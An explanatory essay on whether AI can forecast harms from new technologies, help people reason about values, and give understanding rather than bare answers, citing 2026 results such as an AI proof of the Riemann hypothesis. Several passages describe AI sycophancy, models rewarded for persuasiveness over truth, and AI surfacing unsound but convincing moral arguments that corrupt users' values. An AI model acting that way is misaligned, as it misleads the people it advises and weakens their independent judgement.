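Much of the bots' advantage comes from research that people don't have time to do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. This lets it base almost every part of a forecast on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. For a new technology, somebody has to decide which cases are similar. In 1930, someone could have compared CFCs with other refrigerants, which poisoned people and caught fire, and concluded that CFCs were remarkably safe. Comparing them with other long-lasting chemicals might have led to a more cautious answer, but nobody had a list of such chemicals and how each had turned out.

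This problem is less severe when a new product does harm in a familiar way. If a chemical closely resembles a known poison, a model with access to every toxicology paper should detect the resemblance before a busy official does.

Long-term forecasting improves slowly because outcomes take so long to arrive. Superforecasters can distinguish events that will happen from events that won't about as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters can at 60 days, but mesothelioma takes decades to appear after exposure to asbestos. A developer who trained a model on 30-year forecasts would have to wait 30 years to correct it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) argues that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes that people are still better than AI at predicting years ahead,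 according to the Hindustan Times, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

Companies partly get around the delay by giving a bot only the data available at some past date and scoring its forecasts of what followed. Researchers could try this with technologies too, by training a model only on texts from before 1930 and asking it about CFCs. An ordinary model wouldn't work for this test because its training data already covers the ozone hole. But there have been only a few dozen well-documented cases like CFCs, and a developer who adjusted a model until it got those right might only have taught it to recognise those cases.

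Policy questions are also conditional. An official wants to know what will happen to children's health *if* the government bans an additive, and if it doesn't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

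Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the cities most likely to ban an additive are the ones where children are already ill. A forecaster could then correctly predict that children in cities with a ban will be less healthy than children elsewhere, even though the ban helps them. The official needs a causal forecast, in which the ban is the only difference. Alexander suggests that AI could approximate one by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a human, but an AI would only need more computing. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also corrects only for the factors somebody has included, and with a new technology the important one may be missing.

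The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test how well AI makes causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with history. The game might show whether AI is worse at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. But it can't show how well AI predicts consequences that nobody has programmed, because the game's designers chose the effects of every invention.

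Forecasts can also change what they predict. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that a forecast can fulfil itself by influencing governments, markets or public opinion. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If an AI gives an 80 per cent chance that a product will injure many people, and the government bans the product in time, the injuries never happen and the AI gets a Brier penalty of 0.64. A forecast of "80 per cent if nobody acts" would be fairer, but it would go unscored after the ban because its condition wasn't met. Either way, the most useful warnings add nothing to the record of success by which people would learn to rely on the system.

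A system could also do very well on a general benchmark with almost no ability to identify rare disasters. Suppose two of 100 new technologies will cause a disaster. A forecaster who gives every technology a zero chance of disaster gets a Brier score of 0.020. A far better forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to each of ten technologies, including both dangerous ones, and zero to the rest. Regulators could focus on those ten, yet this forecaster scores 0.016, which is only 0.004 better. That is a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters.

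### Questions nobody asks

Forecasting tournaments only test questions that the organisers think to ask. If someone in 1930 had asked whether CFCs from refrigerators would poison people, a good forecaster would have correctly said no, but nobody would have asked whether CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

AI can also help write the questions. According to a co-founder of Mantic, quoted in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the most advanced models can already write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since a language model can easily list a thousand ways a technology might do harm. It is harder to decide which of them to take seriously. If two of the thousand are real, and a model flags both but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, people get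 about 52 warnings and have to investigate all of them to find the two.

AI may help more by doing the science. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland found the danger to the ozone layer by working out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere, not by consulting base rates. They did this 11 years before anyone reported a hole. An AI system that can reason about a mechanism like this could in principle warn people about a harm with no precedent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives progress on open mathematical problems as one reason for believing that language models could reason at the edge of human knowledge. But chemistry and biology also need measurements. Molina and Rowland took up the question only after another scientist had detected CFCs in the air.

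### How far forecasters missed on AI

AI is itself a new technology, and forecasters have recently made many predictions about it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

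| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
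| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one that year. An event with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, so this forecast alone proves little, but it fits a pattern of misses in the same direction.

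Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread test scores. When models improve steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard test can reflect as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so a test may look nearly impossible a year or two before models master it.

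Most of the misses share a cause, so they are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of independent ones. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A habit of expecting little change would explain both results. Metaculus recommends that habit in the instructions to its own bots, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most tournament questions, but not for questions about a technology that is speeding up. All these forecasts covered less than three years or concerned what AI would be able to do. Predicting what those abilities will lead to is a further step, and errors in predicting the abilities carry over into it.

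### Help without exact predictions

People can prepare for a harm without knowing how likely it is. Pérez-Ortiz distinguishes prediction, which means estimating the most probable outcome, from foresight, which means exploring a range of possible futures, including unexpected ones, and asking which of them people would want. AI can quickly draft many such scenarios. For each one, a ministry could work out what the first sign would be and how it would respond.

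*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes very rapid AI development, was one of the better guides to recent AI progress. By the estimate Todd cites, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which many readers had thought extreme. This is weak evidence for scenarios in general, because people remember the ones that came close. But a reader who had asked in 2025 what to do if the scenario were even roughly right would have been better prepared than one who relied on the superforecasters' median forecast.

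Monitoring requires even less foresight. The Australian state of Victoria used a program that tracked symptoms and patient characteristics across its hospitals, and within four months it had helped officials identify and address six public health problems without anyone having to predict them. Such a system could detect a cluster of unusual illnesses among users of a new product when each doctor had seen only one or two cases.

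It would have been less help with asbestos, because hospitals cannot detect a cancer 30 years before it appears. For slow harms, people have to monitor the cause instead of the illness, as Clair Patterson did with lead. AI might also predict how long a new chemical will last and how far it will spread. Chemists have tested thousands of compounds for these properties, so a model has plenty of data to learn from, and chemists can check its predictions in the laboratory within months. Regulators could then screen every new chemical, before it goes on sale, for the persistence that made the damage from CFCs so hard to undo.

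## Can AI help people work out what they value?

Even if people could predict perfectly what self-copying digital minds would do, they would still have to decide whether the copies should vote. AI systems can help with such a question in four ways, which differ in how much of the judgement they leave to people.

- **Informing.** The AI supplies facts on which a moral judgement depends, such as how quickly copies of a mind come to hold different opinions.
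- **Questioning.** It asks someone who believes in "one mind, one vote" whether they would accept a government elected by 200 million copies of a single voter.
- **Mediating.** It looks for a voting rule that people who disagree could all live with.
- **Concluding.** It tells people which rule is right.

Researchers have run experiments on all four, though nearly all of them measured what happened within an hour or a few weeks.

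### Facts and questions

Some moral disagreements are really disagreements about facts. British parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine cared about their children's health as much as other parents did, and an accurate account of the risks could have changed their decision without changing their values.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether an AI can correct such beliefs. In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the model's claims found almost all of them true. But the researchers had chosen topics with well-established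 facts and told the model which side to take, and nobody could do that for the question of whether a copy is a separate person.

Questioning suits that kind of problem better, because the AI doesn't need to know the answer. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether divisive political claims followed from the reasons given for them. Some saw an AI's explanation of what was wrong with the argument, and others saw the same point as a question. The questions helped people spot flawed arguments more than the explanations did.

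The participants were checking a stranger's logic, which is easier than examining one's own convictions. When a question exposes a conflict between two things a person believes, the person also has to choose which to give up. Philosophers call adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together "reflective equilibrium". An AI could speed this up by working out what each principle implies in hundreds of cases, but the result might be a consistent set of bad values. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, raises this possibility about AI systems themselves, since careful reflection may only make beliefs more coherent without correcting a wrong starting point.

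### Finding common ground

The best-known experiment on mediation is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that political rules get their legitimacy from free discussion among equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
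2. A language model drafts several statements meant to speak for the whole group. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the ones that do best when it combines the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and found it clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to be closer together after the discussion. The revised statements also included minority criticisms, not just the majority's opinion. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

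A 56 per cent preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional training. The members also never spoke to each other. The system did not check whether what they wrote was true, so if a group shares a factual mistake, it will help the members agree on that mistake.

Mediation can also help without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired more than 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun control and gave some of them AI suggestions for rephrasing their messages more respectfully. The partners of those who got suggestions rated the conversations more highly and became more willing to respect the other side, but opinions on gun control did not change. For people who must agree on a common rule by next month, mediation has to bring views somewhat closer, but people who are still working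 out what they think may be better off continuing to disagree.

Later projects have been larger but less controlled. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for its future, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. More than half the ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. However, the residents had chosen to take part, and the ideas had no cost estimates, which made them easier to support. People may also be harder to recruit when they know AI is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse.

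A mediator can only reconcile the views of the people who take part. If only slave owners had used a Habermas Machine in 1850, it might have produced a moderate, well-written statement that all of them could endorse.

### Advice on right and wrong

AI systems already give moral advice that people rate highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column, with that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. A sample of 900 Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

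These are ratings of how good the advice seemed, and they may partly reflect fluent writing. They also seem to depend on what people know about the adviser. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), Myers and Everett report experiments with about 2,600 people. Participants trusted an AI moral adviser less than a human who gave the same advice, and those who agreed with the AI about one case still expected to disagree with it about later ones.

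People may follow an adviser even when they distrust it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans before asking for their own judgement. The participants' judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without reading the answer.

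That model is long outdated, but *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a related fault in several later ones. The models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question to make "no" mean the opposite action could reverse their advice. They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers traced both biases largely to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers can probably fix a bias like the one towards "no" once someone has found it, because everyone agrees that rewording a question should not change the answer. A bias towards a consistent but mistaken moral view is much harder to find.

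Even excellent advice from AI could leave people less able to judge for themselves. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold suggest that people will want powerful machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", and ask how much autonomy people would lose to machines that hold people to that standard. An AI that persuades a country to abolish a cruel practice prevents suffering, but citizens who cannot say why the practice was wrong may fail to recognise other cruel practices.

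### Why good philosophy is hard to train

No experiment has scored moral advice as right or wrong the way ForecastBench scores forecasts, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. This is a practical example of Dai's problem of metaphilosophy, which is that nobody can yet explain what makes philosophical reasoning good.

Other fields have at least a partial explanation. A mathematician can check a proof line by line against explicit rules. For science there is an idealised standard called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each one a starting weight:

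*starting weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)*

A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, which makes "prefer the simpler explanation" precise. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but it gives scientists an idea of what perfect reasoning from data would be. Philosophers have nothing comparable for questions such as whether two identical minds matter twice as much as one.

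Developers usually improve a model by rewarding it for good answers. They can check code by running it and forecasts by waiting for the outcome, but they mostly have to rely on somebody's opinion to judge a philosophical essay. A model rewarded for convincing people may learn to do that without getting closer to the truth. In its 2026 interview with Dai, Forethought asks whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

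One reply is that philosophy is less unusual than this suggests. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that it differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, the methods that taught AI systems mathematics and biology may work for philosophy too. Philosophers can sometimes check an idea far more easily than they can find it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier persuaded most of his profession, with only three pages of counterexamples, that knowledge is more than justified true belief. But a counterexample can only show that a theory is wrong. To show that an argument for a theory is sound, one may have to consider every objection, every reply to each objection and so on, much as a chess player has to examine every other move to prove that one is the best.

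Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that philosophy rarely needs experiments, so AI systems could work through its questions as fast as they can think. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, but they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and AI systems may do the same. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent, and thinks that even systems that fell short would probably get closer to the truth than humans. The argument from human ability is weakest on the questions that matter most here, the ones Dai worries about. Philosophers largely agree that the external world is real but remain divided on these questions, so it is unclear how much knowledge there is for an AI to acquire in the same way.

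In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research and make the subject more capital-intensive, because progress will depend partly on paying for computing. Strohmaier also notes that philosophy journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. If editors struggle to tell the good papers from the bad, spending more on computing will mostly increase the number of papers they have to sort.

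### People, examples or an explicit method

Three of the routes that Dai listed in 2019 would each supply the missing competence from a different source.

People could work out the answers themselves, without having to trust a machine's judgement, but the work would be slow, and Dai doubts that AI could speed it up much. In the comments on his essay, he told Shah that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much either. Shah saw no reason to believe this. He suggested that AI might have more room to improve on humans in philosophy than in technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy but fairly good at technology, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. The problem's vague boundaries also make work on it difficult to organise. One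 reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem is by definition doing metaphilosophy.

An AI could instead learn from human examples, as current models largely do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so Bentham's Bulldog proposes getting AI beyond human level by having philosophers grade one generation of systems on the quality of their reasoning. The best of those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

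Errors could accumulate over generations of graders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation has a 90 per cent chance of rewarding better reasoning and otherwise rewards something that only resembles it. The chance of ten correct steps in a row is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Later graders might catch an earlier mistake, but they might also have learned to reward it. In another Forethought interview, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. The same interview discusses how graders that reject moral conclusions humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. Such graders would probably have rejected the idea that women should vote if they had existed in 1700.

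The examples are also a problem. Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. An AI that copied how people reason without adopting their conclusions might avoid some of this risk, but nobody can cleanly separate the reasoning from the conclusions in human writing.

The remaining route is to give the AI an explicit method. In the prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis proposes definitions of philosophy and wisdom, hoping that precise definitions would let people tell successful reasoning from failure. The difficulty is that people would have to judge these definitions using the kind of reasoning being defined.

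The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a way to choose a method without settling that first. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several advanced AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another might favor simple theories. The developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then use the systems that did best to answer the questions whose answers can't be checked.

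This is probably the best of the proposals, because some of the answers can be checked against reality. But success on checkable questions may not carry over to ethics. Preferring simple theories has worked well in physics. In ethics, one of the simplest theories is that people should maximise total happiness, and many reject it because it could require them to sacrifice an innocent person. The success of simple theories in physics gives no reason to think that simplicity should outweigh that objection. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions on which very different methods agree. Agreement would be good evidence if the methods were independent, but weaker evidence if all the systems had learned their moral intuitions from the same books.

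While people decide between these routes, they may not be able to keep AI systems out of philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. For instance, an AI that a hospital uses to allocate organs may face a case that its instructions don't cover. Carlsmith rejects the stronger claim that people must build AI systems they would trust to rule the universe, and so sets a more achievable standard. Dai sets a higher standard, and has argued that if a pause in AI development lasted until people could build aligned systems with both philosophical and strategic competence, later pauses would be much easier.

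### Help that damages people's judgement

Dai also worries that an AI could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. Image-recognition programs can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool them, and human values may have similar weak points. An AI that gave its user great power very quickly could put them in situations where their moral sense gives almost random answers. One that looked for whatever its user enjoyed most might find something like social media but much more addictive. An AI asked for moral arguments might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

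A capable AI could be more dangerous than a weak one when helping people work out their values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible arguments on some moral question and 100 of them are sound. A careful reader accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments and 10 per cent of the unsound ones, which comes to 90 of each. If the AI searches all 1,000 and presents those the reader will find convincing, half of them will be unsound. Without that search, the reader would meet only a few of these arguments, and friends would have time to object to each. Somebody who wanted to manipulate the reader could do far more harm by having the AI search only for arguments that lead to one conclusion.

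Dai and Shah disagreed about how hard the unintended damage would be to avoid. Shah thought that people who supervise AI systems and care about philosophy would also worry about their values drifting and would tell the AI so, and that a corrigible AI would then take care. Dai replied that competition will make companies build AI systems that obey their customers, many of whom won't be so cautious. If the systems obeyed the companies instead, the companies would gain tremendous power, which also corrupts people. A cautious AI might also have to ask its user many questions, and the questions themselves could do damage. If an AI asked someone every day which of their friends they would sacrifice for a larger benefit, that person might come to think about friends differently.

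Shah answered that the AI could postpone the risky questions while it helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted. This is sensible if the questions can wait, but a government that has to decide within a month whether to give digital minds legal rights cannot wait for philosophers to develop a theory. Dai preferred to work on AI systems that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or that can consult an idealised model of human thinking to undo damage to people's values afterwards. Both approaches lead back to metaphilosophy, or at least to problems close to it.

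Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter on one of Dai's posts took the opposite view, that reflection is dangerous and gut instinct is the safeguard. If someone has a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong, one would hope that the gut feeling wins. But instinct has often needed correcting, as with slavery or the treatment of foreigners. People are probably safest when reflection and instinct can check each other and a conflict between them makes people slow down. An AI that tries to settle its user's doubts quickly could prevent this.

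No experiment has tested Dai's worry directly, since that would mean following people's values for years as AI changed their lives. The trolley-problem study shows that a few sentences can change a person's moral judgement without the person noticing, but it does not show that the change lasts or makes people's values worse. Dai adds that aligned AI might take people's values in a worse direction than no AI would, but in a better one than unaligned AI would.

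### Models and people learning from each other

Companies train language models on what people write, and people increasingly write with the help of language models. A small slant in the original texts could therefore grow as it passes back and forth between people and models.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed on a small scale that AI can amplify people's biases in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one experiment, people looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, a slight bias. An AI trained on their answers said "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. New participants who saw the AI's judgements gradually became more biased, and by the end said "more sad" about 61 per cent of the time. People who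 interacted only with other people influenced one another much less.

Opinions can shift in a similar way. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side in the post and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

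There is less evidence on whether this is already narrowing public opinion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) simulated the loop and also examined records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell abruptly after new versions of the model came out, and stayed lower. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the new versions may also have attracted different users or been used for different tasks. The simulation shows that beliefs can become locked in when models and users keep learning from each other, but it cannot show how quickly this would happen among people who are also influenced by other sources, such as newspapers and family.

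AI can also widen the range of arguments people meet. Someone whose neighbours all share the same religion or politics can privately ask a model for the best case against it, without offending anyone. The Habermas Machine's revised statements included minority objections that a hurried chairperson might have left out. But if developers reward a model for getting good ratings, and it gets them by agreeing with its users, it will confirm what each of them already thinks, a tendency called sycophancy. Each political camp could then have its own AI adviser supplying better arguments for what it already believed, and opinion might not narrow to a single view.

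### Institutions that can live with disagreement

Even if AI cannot bring people to the right moral answers, institutions might keep the wrong ones from doing lasting harm. Democracies function without agreement about justice because they hold regular elections, let courts protect minorities between them, and allow opponents to publish their objections. AI can help such institutions without settling moral questions. A parliament can use an AI mediator to find a rule on digital minds, and give the rule an end date because the mediator may have missed something. A country could also require public bodies to consult models from several developers, which would weaken the feedback loop.

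Institutions for making decisions may matter more than philosophical agreement on questions people can safely revisit, but the choice of institution also depends on values. Some rule has to determine who votes, what a majority may not do and how long a discussion lasts, and different rules could lead the same people to different conclusions. Two groups that start with the same opinions about digital minds may reach very different conclusions if one decides by majority after a week and the other needs near-unanimity after ten years. An AI could compare such rules and show people where each would probably lead, but to choose between them it would have to take a view on what the discussion is supposed to achieve.

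## Does AI assistance give people understanding or only answers?

An AI adviser can be right about a forecast or a voting rule without helping its users understand why. People who understand an answer can explain why it is correct, apply it to new cases and notice when it fails. Suppose an AI system had correctly told a minister in 1935 to keep CFCs out of refrigerators. A minister who understood the advice could have explained that the chemicals drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. The minister would also have distrusted any long-lived substitute containing chlorine, and known which measurements could prove the theory wrong.

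A person can have one of these abilities without another. An experienced nurse may notice that a treatment is failing without being able to explain how it works. A group can also understand something that none of its members fully understands, as with the engineers who design an airliner.

### An argument nobody can follow

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse for that reason, they permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

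Christiano thinks competition makes it risky for a country to refuse proposals it doesn't yet understand, because it will fall behind countries that don't wait. He thinks some of the problem would remain without competition, perhaps a third, because most people want nicer things next year.

In practice, the physicists have options between accepting and refusing. They could ask for a slightly worse design that they can follow, build a small version first, or spend a year studying the argument. A small trial is harder if the proposal is to release a genetic change that spreads by itself through wild mosquitoes. All these options take time, so how serious the dilemma is depends largely on how quickly people can understand an argument that an AI has found.

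### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is an unusually clear test case. A computer can check every step of a proof, so people can be sure that an answer is right before anyone understands it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, and the organisations behind Lean confirmed it the next day. He published no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said one would run to about 60,000 pages.

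*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Claude worked too fast near the end for Alpöge to absorb its steps, and he had to study them afterwards to teach them in seminars.

According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected extracting the ideas to take years. People started on this quickly. The table draws on MeteoWeb and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

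| Date in 2026 | Version of the proof | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's original | 17.4 million lines of code |
| 25 November | A shorter version by Luke Sernau of Anthropic, colleagues and Claude | 76,000 lines, or about 300,000 in a more readable form |
| Late November | Michael Rubinstein's outline of the main argument | 15 steps |
| Late November | Two attempts at a full account in ordinary mathematical language, written largely with AI | 1,155 and 1,687 pages |
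| 2 December | Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, written with help from ChatGPT | 6 pages |

Holtz's note gives readers part of an explanation. It defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz proves that if the running total of these samples grows no faster than a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single exception to the hypothesis would push the total above the limit. A mathematician can follow this and explain it to a colleague. The hardest part is showing that the total stays below the limit, and for that Holtz refers readers to the Lean proof.

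On 29 November, the company Axiom Math extended the method to a wider family of functions, taking three published results as given. The extension shows that the method applies to new cases, but it is weak evidence that people can apply the method without AI, because Axiom uses AI agents to do mathematics.

People caught up faster with another result. The exponential time hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The solver must determine whether any set of choices meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, so each extra choice doubles the work. The hypothesis stated that no method could avoid exponential growth:

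*time needed ≥ 2^(cn), for some constant c above 0*

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that this is false. The proof gives a method whose exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, roughly as *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*).

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof of the AI's result within two days. They accepted a less efficient method to make the argument easier to follow. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages. In a statement reproduced by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out approaches.

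Fortnow could also explain the result's limits to his readers. It gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many extra choices. Someone who knew only that the hypothesis was false might have expected it to give one.

Mathematicians gave these two results exceptional attention. In October OpenAI released 377 results at once. Maksym Radziwiłł says he reduced the 49-page argument for one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, to half a page within weeks, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. But if each result took one mathematician three months to digest, the batch would take 94 years of work. AI can do some of that work, as it did for Holtz, but people still have to read what it writes.

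### What mathematicians disagree about

Human proofs can also be too long for anyone to grasp. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, takes up about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the problem by taking a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

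The classification turned out to be correct, but mathematicians had relied on it for decades even though parts of the written argument did not work. The computer was better than people at finding errors, and experts can use its list of them to see where to revise their own understanding. But a line-by-line check doesn't explain why there are no other simple groups.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss the solution and simplify it until it could go into a textbook, and students would develop their skills on related problems. The medallists worry that AI companies produce solutions without most of this work, and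 faster than anyone else can do it.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two objections. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is valuable but points out that long before AI arrived, universities were rewarding people for how many papers they published. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and argues that it has always been selective, since mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't fully understood.

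De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share and learn from, so they don't count the original Lean file as one. This is mainly a dispute about the word "proof". The Riemann hypothesis is true whatever the file is called, and the later versions have begun to supply what De Toffoli and Duede found missing.

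Nguyen is right that mathematicians can use results they do not understand. A theorem stays true while they study it, and hardly anyone is harmed if that takes ten years. A government deciding whether to release the modified mosquitoes cannot be as certain, because no computer can check every consequence. Once released, the mosquitoes will keep breeding while experts study the argument.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

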